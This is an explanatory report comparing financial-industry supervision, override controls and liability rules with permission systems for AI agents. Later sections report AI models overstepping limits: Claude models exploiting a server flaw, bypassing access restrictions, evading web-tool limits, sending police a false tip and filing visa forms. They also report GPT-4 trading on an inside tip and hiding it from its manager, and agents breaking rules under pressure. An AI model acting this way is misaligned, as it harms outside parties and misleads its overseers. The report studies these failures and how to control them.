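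Citigroup's warnings had been becoming less effective for some time. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits and later said that traders often saw it because of data problems. This time the warning was accurate, because a software update had put limits on the wrong orders. Three months earlier, internal auditors had reported that managers did not monitor overrides of soft blocks in the same order system.

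On another system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the approval Citigroup's policy required. They didn't know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but raising a limit removes the warning from every later order below the new level, so it needs at least as much scrutiny as a single override.

### Independence Capital's approvals

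A separate reviewer can read the documents and still approve a bad trade. In January 2026 Independence Capital, a broker in Ohio, and its supervisor Dennis Twarogowski settled a case about speculative bonds without admitting or denying the findings. FINRA found that the firm's representatives had recommended $443,000 of these bonds to nine retail clients, four of them seniors. Twarogowski approved each sale after reviewing the application documents.

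The bonds were GWG's L Bonds, which Western International Securities also sold, according to *GWG Holdings Class L Bonds*, a summary by Guiliano Law Group, which represents investors. The nine clients had low, moderate or medium risk tolerances, and none had speculative objectives.

This approval had several features of a sound override. A named supervisor looked at the documents before each sale, and other people had made the recommendations. But FINRA found that he had not reasonably assessed whether the bonds fitted the clients' profiles, particularly given how much of their money went into them. The firm had to pay $168,680 in partial restitution, plus interest. FINRA fined Twarogowski $5,000 and suspended him from supervisory roles for three months.

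The law firm Ashurst describes a similar settlement from March 2026 in *FINRA Enforcement Signals Higher Bar for Complex Product Supervision Under Reg BI*. The settling firm's procedures had alerted a supervisor to the relevant facts about the clients, but the supervisor approved the recommendations anyway. Ashurst warns against review processes that lend themselves to "rubber-stamping".

Firms can make rubber-stamping harder by requiring more than a click for approval. The system could calculate what share of the client's savings the bond would take up, and require the supervisor to explain why that share suits someone with a moderate risk tolerance. A careless supervisor could still type nonsense, but a later reviewer would see it.

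### Why approving everything looks accurate

Even a fairly good check produces mostly false alarms when bad orders are rare. Suppose a broker receives 1,000 orders, of which 10 are bad, and a check flags 9 of the bad orders and 90 of the good ones. The reviewer gets 99 alerts, and the chance that any one of them is about a bad order is

9 / (9 + 90) = 1/11, or about 9 per cent

A reviewer who approves all 99 orders without reading them is right 90 times, or 91 per cent of the time, but lets all 9 bad orders through. Another reviewer reads carefully, stops 8 of the bad orders and wrongly refuses 9 good ones. She is right 89 times, or 90 per cent, so a firm that judges its reviewers by accuracy would rate her slightly below the one who reads nothing.

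The firm should instead count separately how many bad orders a reviewer stops and how many good ones he refuses. Because real bad orders are rare, the firm could add test orders with known faults to the queue, provided they can't execute. It can also reduce false alarms. If the check flagged only 9 good orders instead of 90, the reviewer would have 18 alerts to read, and approving them all would be correct only half the time.

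### How people answer an agent's prompts

AI agents can ask for permission far more often than a trader does. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless.

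Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous permission request. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an AI agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

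These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with its own automatic reviewer. The fall over a session suggests fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skim them, and 20.6 per cent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6 per cent said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

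Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and lists failures of user review as a contributing factor in 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports, and uninformative prompts, such as those that give only a script's name, were a factor in 31.

Clearer prompts may help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. All the prompts described actions in plain language. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones. They did far better than Anthropic's testers,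 but the tasks were very different and the session was short, with only 18 prompts.

Another group in Yan's study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions. The "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered, however tired the user was. But the group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. It isn't clear why they approved more than the people who saw every action. They may have taken each prompt as a sign that their rules were working. Yan also recruited some of this group later, so the assignment was not fully random.

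Software that learns from users' past approvals could make the problem worse. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies how people make permission decisions, to help software make those decisions for them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If the retired client approves her fiftieth prompt without reading it, software that learned from that click would stop asking her about something she had never considered.

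### Anthropic's automatic reviewer

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In August 2026 it made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The system handles actions in three ways:

1. It allows tools that only read or search, along with actions the user has specifically permitted. It ignores permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code.
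2. It allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier copies.
3. It sends everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, to a separate AI model that can block them.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't lead the reviewer to a bad decision, much as a firm shouldn't let traders approve their own overrides. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. The reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

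The automatic reviewer in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6 per cent.

The reviewer did less well on subtler cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. None of these tests measured whether such a reviewer could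 judge an investment, a judgement that depends much more on the client's circumstances.

### When to block, prompt or allow

The choice between a hard block and a prompt depends partly on how many mistakes the person catches. Suppose the retired client's policy engine flags unusually large orders, and one in every 11 flagged orders is a mistake that would cost her $1,000. Blocking a good order costs her $50 through delay. For every 11 flagged orders, a hard block saves her $1,000 and costs her $500, a net gain of $500. A prompt saves her $1,000 × *r*, where *r* is the share of mistakes she catches. If she approves the good orders and her time costs almost nothing, the prompt is better when

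1,000*r* > 500, or *r* > 0.5

If she caught 59.6 per cent of mistakes, like the people in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action, the prompt would be slightly better than the block. If she caught 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the prompt would save only $136, and the block would be much better. If fatigue works as Anthropic's figures suggest, each trivial prompt also makes her less likely to catch the next serious mistake.

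| Response | When it fits | Examples for the retired client's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | The possible harm is severe or hard to undo, and good exceptions are rare | Sending money to an account she has not registered; changing its own limits; buying unrated bonds |
| Prompt | The action matters, and she knows something the software doesn't | Selling a fund at a loss; placing an unusually large order |
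| Neither | The action is harmless, easy to undo or within limits she has already set | Reading prices; drafting a report; buying $5,000 of a bond fund on her approved list |

The agent's user needs a way around a hard block when it is wrong, such as registering a new account herself through a channel the agent can't use. A brokerage can require a second person to approve such a change, but the user may have nobody to ask. A day's delay before the change takes effect would at least give her time to reconsider.

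When the agent has to ask for approval, the policy engine should write the prompt from the fields of the tool call, because the agent might describe its proposal too favourably. "Sell all of fund A and buy fund B, at a cost of $1,600" is much more informative than the name of a tool. If several warnings apply, the most serious should come first. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise a user might refuse one switch between funds and get a request for a slightly different one a minute later.

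It may be better still to ask the retired client earlier, when the agent proposes a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of those plans are probably rejected for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections suggest that people do read plans. The client could approve a plan to put $40,000 into three named bond funds and switch between them at most once a year. The policy engine could then check every order against that plan and interrupt her only if an order departed from it.

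## Breach, repair and liability

A client may find an order in her account that should not be there, even if she reads every plan her agent proposes. The finance industry has had to work out who finds such mistakes, who fixes them and who pays for them.

### From discovery to correction

Suppose the charity's $80,000 share order went through although it broke the 5 per cent cap on any one issuer, because a data vendor listed one of the company's subsidiaries as a separate business. The charity now holds $530,000 of the company's securities, or 5.3 per cent of its portfolio, which is an active breach. A careful firm would respond roughly like this:

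1. A compliance officer finds the breach by comparing the portfolio with the mandate, using a second source on who owns the subsidiary. The vendor's list would give her the same wrong answer that it gave the pre-trade check.
2. She blocks further purchases of the company's securities, both for the charity and for any other client whose checks rely on that list.
3. The manager sells the $30,000 of shares above the cap.
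4. The firm works out what the mistake cost the charity and pays it.
5. The firm tells the charity, and also the regulator if the rules require it.
6. The firm corrects the record and looks for other trades that the error let through. At Western Asset, one wrong field affected 99 accounts.

The block comes before the sale because a repair can also go wrong. Knight Capital's technicians tried to fix a fault while orders were still going out, and spread it to seven more servers.

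Catching a mistake quickly matters more when software makes it. Suppose the retired client's agent should buy $100 of a fund once a day but buys it once a minute. If she notices after half an hour, it has spent $3,000. By the end of a 390-minute trading day, it has spent $39,000, nearly everything in the account.

### Who keeps a gain and who bears a loss

The usual convention in asset management is that the firm pays for any loss its mistake causes and the client keeps any gain. If the shares fall by 10 per cent before the manager sells the extra $30,000, the firm owes the charity $3,000. If they rise by 10 per cent, the charity keeps the $3,000. If the firm instead kept the gains and the charity bore the losses, the firm could profit from its mistakes at the charity's risk and would have little reason to prevent them.

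The amount owed depends on what would have happened without the breach. The $80,000 purchase lost $8,000, but the manager would presumably have bought the $50,000 that the cap allowed anyway, so the breach accounts for only the loss on the other $30,000. The comparison would be harder if he had bought shares in a banned tobacco company, because he might argue that he would otherwise have bought a different share that fell just as far, and that the mistake therefore cost nothing. The two sides can avoid this argument by agreeing in advance to compare the returns on mistaken purchases with those on cash or an index.

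A loss can also hide the breach that caused it. If all the company's securities fall by 10 per cent, the charity's holding drops to $477,000, or 4.8 per cent of the portfolio. A check that night would show no breach, although the firm still owes the charity $3,000. To find such breaches, the firm has to recheck past trades as well as current holdings. Similarly, past actions have to be checked to find out whether an AI agent briefly exceeded its permissions and then returned within them.

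A firm that makes two mistakes may want to use the gain on one to offset the loss on the other. That seems fair if the gain and the loss came from a single error, such as buying the wrong share in place of the right one. If they came from separate errors, the firm would be taking back a gain that already belonged to the client.

Clients can abuse the convention as well. A client who is allowed to wait months before deciding whether to accept a mistaken purchase will keep it if its price has risen and hand it back if it has fallen. The firm should therefore report the mistake at once, and the client should have to choose quickly.

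Passive breaches come from market movements or withdrawals. The manager has done nothing wrong, so he doesn't normally owe compensation. A mandate may give him a period, say 30 days, to get back within the limit, so that he can wait for a reasonable price instead of selling into a falling market. He may not add to the excess during that time.

### Invesco Perpetual

A fund at Invesco Perpetual, a large British manager, did add to it. British rules let a retail fund hold up to 10 per cent of its assets in one company, as long as its holdings above 5 per cent don't together exceed 40 per cent. On 25 November 2010 a rise in one company's share price took the fund's holding to 5.01 per cent. The whole holding then counted towards the 40 per cent limit, and the total reached 44.46 per cent.

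The FCA called this breach unavoidable. Selling shares in that company worth roughly 0.01 per cent of the fund would have ended the breach, because the total without the company would have been about 39.45 per cent if nothing else had changed. The next day the fund bought more of the company's shares. Invesco Perpetual later paid the fund over £1.5 million for the resulting loss.

Between May 2008 and November 2012, the firm recorded 33 trades that broke investment limits, across 15 funds. The trades fell under three rules:

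| Limit | Trades in breach | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of holdings across companies | 22 | £1.74 million |
| No more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares | 8 | £3.33 million |
| Concentration, such as 10 per cent of one issuer's debt | 3 | Just over £200,000 |

Only 11 of the 33 breaches caused losses, which came to nearly £5.3 million. The firm repaid the full amount, as British rules required, and in April 2014 the FCA fined it £18.643 million. The fine was about three and a half times the compensation, but it also covered other failings. The firm had used derivatives to add as much as £1 billion of exposure to some funds without properly explaining the risk to investors. Although these funds beat the British share index over the period, the FCA treated the poor disclosure as serious because the borrowed exposure could also have magnified losses.

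The FCA also found that the firm kept poor records. Its bond managers wrote trades on paper, and in 2010 and 2011 staff failed to enter 9 per cent of them into the computer system the same day. One trade took 27 days to enter. Until staff entered a trade, the compliance checks ran on incomplete data. An AI agent's log would have the same gap if the agent had to report its own actions and sometimes failed to, so the policy engine should log each call as it passes through.

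### The firm's duty to supervise

Invesco Perpetual managed the funds itself, so there was little doubt about who should pay. A brokerage might instead try to blame the broker who made a bad recommendation. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* prevents this by giving the firm a separate duty to supervise its people, with "final responsibility" for proper supervision. One unsuitable sale can therefore produce two violations, the broker's recommendation and the firm's failure to supervise.

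The firm must assign each broker a qualified supervisor, keep written procedures, and have a qualified supervisor review all its securities transactions and record the review in writing. It must review its business at least once a year, including periodic examinations of client accounts. When someone changes a client's recorded address or investment objectives, the firm needs a documented way to confirm the change with the client or notify her of it. Supervisors may not oversee their own work, and the people they supervise may not control their pay or jobs. A firm too small to arrange this must explain in writing how it will still supervise properly.

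Rule 3110 requires a firm's supervisory system to be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. This standard doesn't make the firm guarantee every recommendation, so a firm with sound procedures can avoid blame for a broker who deceived it. Reid & Rudiger had little hope of that defence because its supervisors had the figures they needed but never calculated the ratios.

Individual supervisors can be liable too. According to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA on Supervision* (2022), FINRA looks first to senior business managers. It regards the chief compliance officer's role as advisory and will charge the officer under Rule 3110 only if the firm gave them supervisory duties, as Reid & Rudiger had done. This stops managers from shifting blame to a compliance officer who only advised them.

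Restitution repays clients who lost money, while disgorgement takes away what the wrongdoer gained. FINRA can also impose fines, suspend or bar individuals, and expel a firm, as it did with Reid & Rudiger. A fine can't deter an AI agent directly, so it has to fall on a company or person behind the agent. But suspension is easy to apply to an agent, which could lose its order tool after a serious mistake or go back to asking for approval of each trade.

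### FINRA enforcement in 2025

FINRA reported 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The figures come from the law firm Eversheds Sutherland. Fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, but only because of one $26 million fine against Robinhood. Restitution fell from $23 million to about $15 million.

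The sanctions came to $154 million with disgorgement, according to ThinkAdvisor's report on the same analysis. Of the 431 cases, 47 involved Reg BI. FINRA's own count is slightly lower, at 44 formal actions, probably because the two counts define a Reg BI case differently. Fines in the 47 cases totalled $4.3 million. Webull Financial paid $1.6 million of that for failings that included late delivery of a required summary for clients. Fines in the other 46 cases averaged less than $60,000.

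These counts reveal very little about how many brokers break the rules. FINRA oversees about 640,000 representatives, so it brought roughly one case for every 1,500 of them. The number of cases is

cases = violations × share detected × share of those formally punished

If FINRA detected and punished half of all violations, there were 862. If it detected and punished 1 per cent, there were 43,100.

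For the same reason, the fall since 2015 doesn't necessarily mean that brokers have become more honest. Brian Rubin, a co-author of the analysis, attributes it partly to a strong stock market and a shrinking number of firms. He also thinks FINRA now settles more problems without enforcement, and in PLANADVISER's *FINRA Had Fewer Cases, More Settlement Money in 2025* he predicts that state regulators will take on more cases.

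The restitution total is also a poor measure of what clients get back, since firms often pay without an order. J.P. Morgan Securities paid more than $55 million to clients who complained about one broker, over three times the restitution FINRA ordered from the whole industry in 2025. And the counts lag events by years. FINRA's examiners flagged Reid & Rudiger's accounts in 2018, but the case will appear in the 2026 figures.

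### When a client's agent trades badly

Suppose the retired client tells her agent to put $4,000 into a bond fund, and it orders $40,000. The fund falls 5 per cent before she notices, so the extra $36,000 has lost $1,800. If a human broker had typed the extra zero, his firm would owe her the $1,800. Under Robinhood's terms for Agentic Trading, which lets customers connect outside agents, she bears the loss. The terms make her responsible for the agent's trades and for monitoring it, and state that she assumes "all risk", even though they also warn that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

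Under agency law, an agent's acts within his authority normally bind the client, and she can claim against him if he exceeds it. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued, so the client is still bound by its authorized acts, but if it exceeds its authority she can claim only against its developer, if at all.

Robinhood's terms can't settle the whole question, because section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the act, its regulations or FINRA's rules. If Reg BI or another rule applies to an agent's trades, the customer can't waive that protection. In their letter of 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether any such rule applies. They also asked what liability AI developers have and, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), whether existing securities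 laws are sufficient. They requested a written answer by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published one.

Rule 3110 probably doesn't fill the gap. It covers a firm's own people and business, and the firm neither employs nor chooses a customer's agent. The required review of all securities transactions seems broad enough to include that agent's orders, but a supervisor could review them for signs of market manipulation without asking whether they suit the customer. But trades by a firm's own agent are part of the firm's business, so the firm would struggle to argue that nobody there was responsible for supervising them.

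There is a reasonable case for leaving the loss with the customer. She chose the agent and wrote its instructions, and Robinhood could not see those instructions or the agent's reasoning. If brokers had to refund every mistake by an outside agent, they would probably close the official connection, and some customers would go back to sharing their passwords. Refunds would also encourage recklessness, because a customer could let an agent gamble, keep the winnings, and claim after each loss that it had misunderstood her.

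But the customer is often badly placed to prevent the mistake. The developer can improve the model and the broker can cap order sizes or add a delay, but she may not know that either is needed. It would make more sense for each party to be liable for the part it controls. The developer would be liable if the agent turned a clear instruction for $4,000 into an order for $40,000, the broker if it accepted an order after the customer had disconnected the agent, and the customer if she had asked for a bad investment by name.

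This division needs evidence of what she asked for. The broker's log would show the same $40,000 order whether or not she wanted it. Her instruction is in the AI platform's records, which the broker may have no right to see. A short mandate that she signs beforehand, like those in AP2, would give everyone the same record.

### Claude's actions on real websites

In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had to carry out detection and repair itself. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions its Claude models took on real websites and servers. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

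In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test on 18 July. The model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder and had a form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

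Detection was slow, and Anthropic did not tell the police until 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the tip until then and found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police put the delay at two months and called it unacceptable. The tip did little harm because the website's spam filter stopped it, not because of any control at Anthropic.

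*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic began reviewing test transcripts in July, initially looking for more serious incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later widened the search, which was still unfinished in October. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The company found three of them in an earlier review, by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests that it thought might have had internet access. The scan left out some tests that also had access, so it missed a case from January that came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

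The halt was much more thorough. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked. It notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House, but did not name most of the organisations. Rijo points out that it also didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of tests in which they occurred, so outsiders can't tell how common such actions are.

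To correct the cause, Anthropic is changing Claude's training and has added automatic blocking. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is better than reading transcripts months later. Rijo reports that the new tooling blocked every case in the October report, but this is only limited reassurance, because a fix should at least catch the mistakes that prompted it.

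The written rule also needs correcting. A better one would prohibit submitting any form on a live site unless someone had approved that site for the test. A ban on police tip forms alone would not have covered another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) identifies these as 20 incomplete visa applications, sent in May and August after practice pages failed to load. If that is right, prompt detection in May might have prevented the August submissions. Tests that need forms could use copies of real pages, and should stop if a copy fails to load.

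### What an agent can undo

If a detective questions someone because of a false tip, the police can delete the tip, but nobody can undo the questioning. Other actions vary just as widely in how much a repair can achieve.

| Action by the agent | Possible repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file under version control | Restore the earlier copy | Usually nothing |
| Places an order that has not yet executed | Cancel it | Usually nothing |
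| Buys a fund | Sell it | A price change, charges and perhaps tax |
| Deletes a file | Restore a backup, if one exists | Loss of any work since the backup |
| Pays an outside account | Ask the bank or the recipient to return the money | Loss of the whole sum |
| Sends an email or a police tip | Send a correction | Whatever the reader has already done |
| Reveals a client's financial records | Ask the recipient to delete them | The recipient's knowledge of them |

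The same action can move down this list as time passes. The retired client can cancel an order only until it executes, which may take a fraction of a second for a popular fund. The business day before settlement doesn't help her, because the trade is already binding. An action is therefore reversible in practice only if somebody notices and responds in time.

A developer can lengthen that time. A policy engine could hold any payment to a new recipient for 24 hours and tell the client immediately, so that she could cancel it with no loss. It could hold emails for ten minutes. The delay would be a nuisance when she owed a plumber money, and useless if she never read the notification. It would hardly be worth having for a $5,000 bond fund order, because she could sell the fund again at a small cost. It would matter far more for an email containing her tax records, because no later payment could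 make them private again once the email had gone.

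## Does the comparison hold?

The case for applying finance's methods to AI agents rests on four premises:

1. An adviser and an AI agent pose the same problem, because each acts for someone who cannot write down every limit in advance.
2. Finance's rules keep most advisers within scope.
3. The conditions that make those rules work also exist for AI agents.
4. The harm that the limits prevent outweighs the useful work they block.

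Each premise could be partly true, in which case only part of finance's method would be worth borrowing.

### Instructions with gaps

Suppose the retired client tells her adviser to keep her $40,000 in a bond fund, and the fund then merges with a riskier one. Her instructions don't cover this. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an *incomplete contract*. The gaps exist either because nobody foresaw some situations or because listing them all would cost too much. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compared incomplete contracts with the problem of telling an AI system what to do, since a designer also can't write down everything she wants from the system.

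Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also stressed that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply the missing terms. The adviser knows he should phone the client about the merger, although she never asked him to. They proposed research into AI systems that could fill gaps in a similar way.

Current agents fill gaps in written policies inconsistently. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined the policies in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found 15 gaps in the airline's policy and two in the retailer's. For example, the airline bans changes to basic economy flights but doesn't mention whether an agent may cancel the booking and make a new one. Some agents did this and others refused, and Cao considers both choices defensible. Three models succeeded in 37 per cent of attempts at the seven airline tasks with gaps, compared with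 51 per cent for the other airline tasks. The benchmark's maintainers were also inconsistent when they revised it. In one task they let a passenger upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight, but in another they forbade this under the same clause.

Advisers and agents both have to act on incomplete instructions, but they often go wrong for different reasons. An adviser may know exactly what his client needs but earn more by selling her something else. Much of Reg BI deals with such conflicts. An agent earns no commission, so a ban on sales contests wouldn't change its behavior.

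The company behind the agent can still have a conflict of interest. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, warn that cheap automated advice could contain conflicts that neither households nor regulators can see. For example, a broker could build an agent that favours the broker's own funds. Conflict rules are therefore still useful, but they must apply to the company.

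### How well finance's rules work

Enforcement cases illustrate how rules fail but don't measure how often they do. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used FINRA's public records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, meaning a customer dispute, disciplinary action or similar event that indicated wrongdoing. Roughly a third of those advisers had more than one such event. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

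Firms do punish misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed it lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year, usually for less pay. So about 72 of every 100 either kept their jobs or found new ones in the industry within a year.

The 7 per cent figure is a crude measure of how many advisers break the rules. It leaves out unnoticed or unreported misconduct but counts anyone with an old offence, so it isn't a yearly rate. Differences between firms are more informative. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer had a record, compared with fewer than one in 100 at Goldman Sachs. These differences persisted after the researchers allowed for business model and regulatory supervision, so a firm's own standards probably matter a great deal.

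Egan, Matvos and Seru couldn't measure what the rules achieve because they had no unregulated advisers to compare with. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) used a better test. Courts in some American states hold that brokers owe clients a fiduciary duty, which requires them to put the client's interest first. Other states had only the weaker suitability standard at the time. The paper compared brokers in neighbouring counties on either side of borders between the two kinds of state, using one large company's sales of deferred annuities, a common retirement product, between 2013 and 2015.

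The counties might differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at advisers who were registered as both brokers and investment advisers. These advisers owed a federal fiduciary duty on both sides of the border. The effect of the state duty is then

effect = (B₁ − B₀) − (D₁ − D₀)

where B is the average return on annuities sold by brokers, D is the same for the advisers with both registrations, and 1 and 0 mark states with and without the duty. Suppose brokers' annuities returned 3.50 per cent with the duty and 3.20 per cent without, while the other group's returned 3.55 and 3.50 per cent. The effect would be 0.30 − 0.05, or 0.25 percentage points.

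Bhattacharya and colleagues found an effect of the same size, after adjusting for risk. It would be worth about $100 a year on the retired client's $40,000. The duty also reduced the number of brokerage firms by 16 per cent. The researchers found evidence that better advice appeared. If the duty had only raised costs, some firms would have left and the range of advice would have narrowed, so it seems to have changed what brokers recommended.

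Even the prospect of a stricter duty may change behaviour. In 2016 the Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that sales of high-expense variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds, fell by 52 per cent after the proposal. Publicity may help too. *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024) reports that "naming and shaming" firms with high misconduct rates was associated with a 10 per cent fall in misconduct.

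Finance's rules therefore improve advisers' conduct, but they don't reliably keep every adviser within scope. These studies measured the effects of duties and publicity, which work on people with money and a reputation to lose. None of them measured pre-trade checks, which would be the easiest part of finance's method to copy for AI agents. The evidence on those checks comes mostly from cases like Knight Capital and Merrill Lynch, which regulators brought because the checks had failed.

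### What finance has that agents may lack

Finance's rules depend on several conditions that are easy to overlook because the industry has had them for so long.

| Condition | In finance | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard identifiers | A listed security has a code that a rule can name | An email or web page has no standard code for what it contains |
| One gateway | A client's order has to go through a broker to reach an exchange | An agent may reach the same system through a tool, a browser or a program it writes |
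| Fear of sanctions | An adviser can lose his job and his licence | Only a company or person behind the agent has anything to lose |
| Human speed | A supervisor may have days to notice a pattern | An agent can act thousands of times before anyone looks |
| Mostly safe inputs | A misleading prospectus can fool an adviser | Hidden instructions in a document can redirect an agent |

Whether an agent has standard identifiers and a single gateway depends on what it can do. One that can only place share orders through a broker's official connection has both, but one that can also browse the web and send email mostly lacks them.

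An agent's freedom to choose its method makes a single gateway harder to arrange. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has to write a report from approved records. It could process the records on the user's computer, or retrieve a larger set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the outside plan may be necessary for that plan, so a system that simply grants what a plan needs would approve it. Zhou and Zhang would instead have the agent look for a plan π that is good enough for the task and satisfies

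A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set the user has already granted. A broker who buys a bond fund rarely faces this problem, because the order looks much the same however he arrived at it.

Hostile inputs are also hard to exclude, because an agent has to follow some of the text it reads, such as the documentation for a new tool. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a program that loads new code while it runs. Web browsers handle such code by checking where it came from and restricting what it can do, but agents usually have no reliable way to do either.

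Speed is the easiest difference to fix, because software can check a tool call as fast as an agent can make it. The remaining difference is that fear of sanctions helps make people obey rules. Training might make agents obey rules without that fear, and researchers can test agents to see how well it works.

### Whether agents obey written rules

In an early test in 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation and gave it an inside tip about a merger. The model often traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and researchers have since tested many newer models on a wider range of tasks.

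*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. One version of each task included an order to reach the target, and another only made the target attractive. A panel of AI models judged the results. Claude Opus 4.7 had no serious violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 had them in 62.8 per cent of its runs. Most models had them in at least 25 per cent of runs. Newer models weren't reliably better than their predecessors, since the violation rate rose in four product families and fell in five.

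The location of a rule matters as well. For *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers simulated seven organisations and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. In one type of case, a payment needed two signatures and had only one. Nobody was available to give permission, so the agent had to stop and report. The researchers put the rule either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In some runs they also told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and sent it back to work up to six times if it did. These are the average violation rates for 12 open models:

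| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

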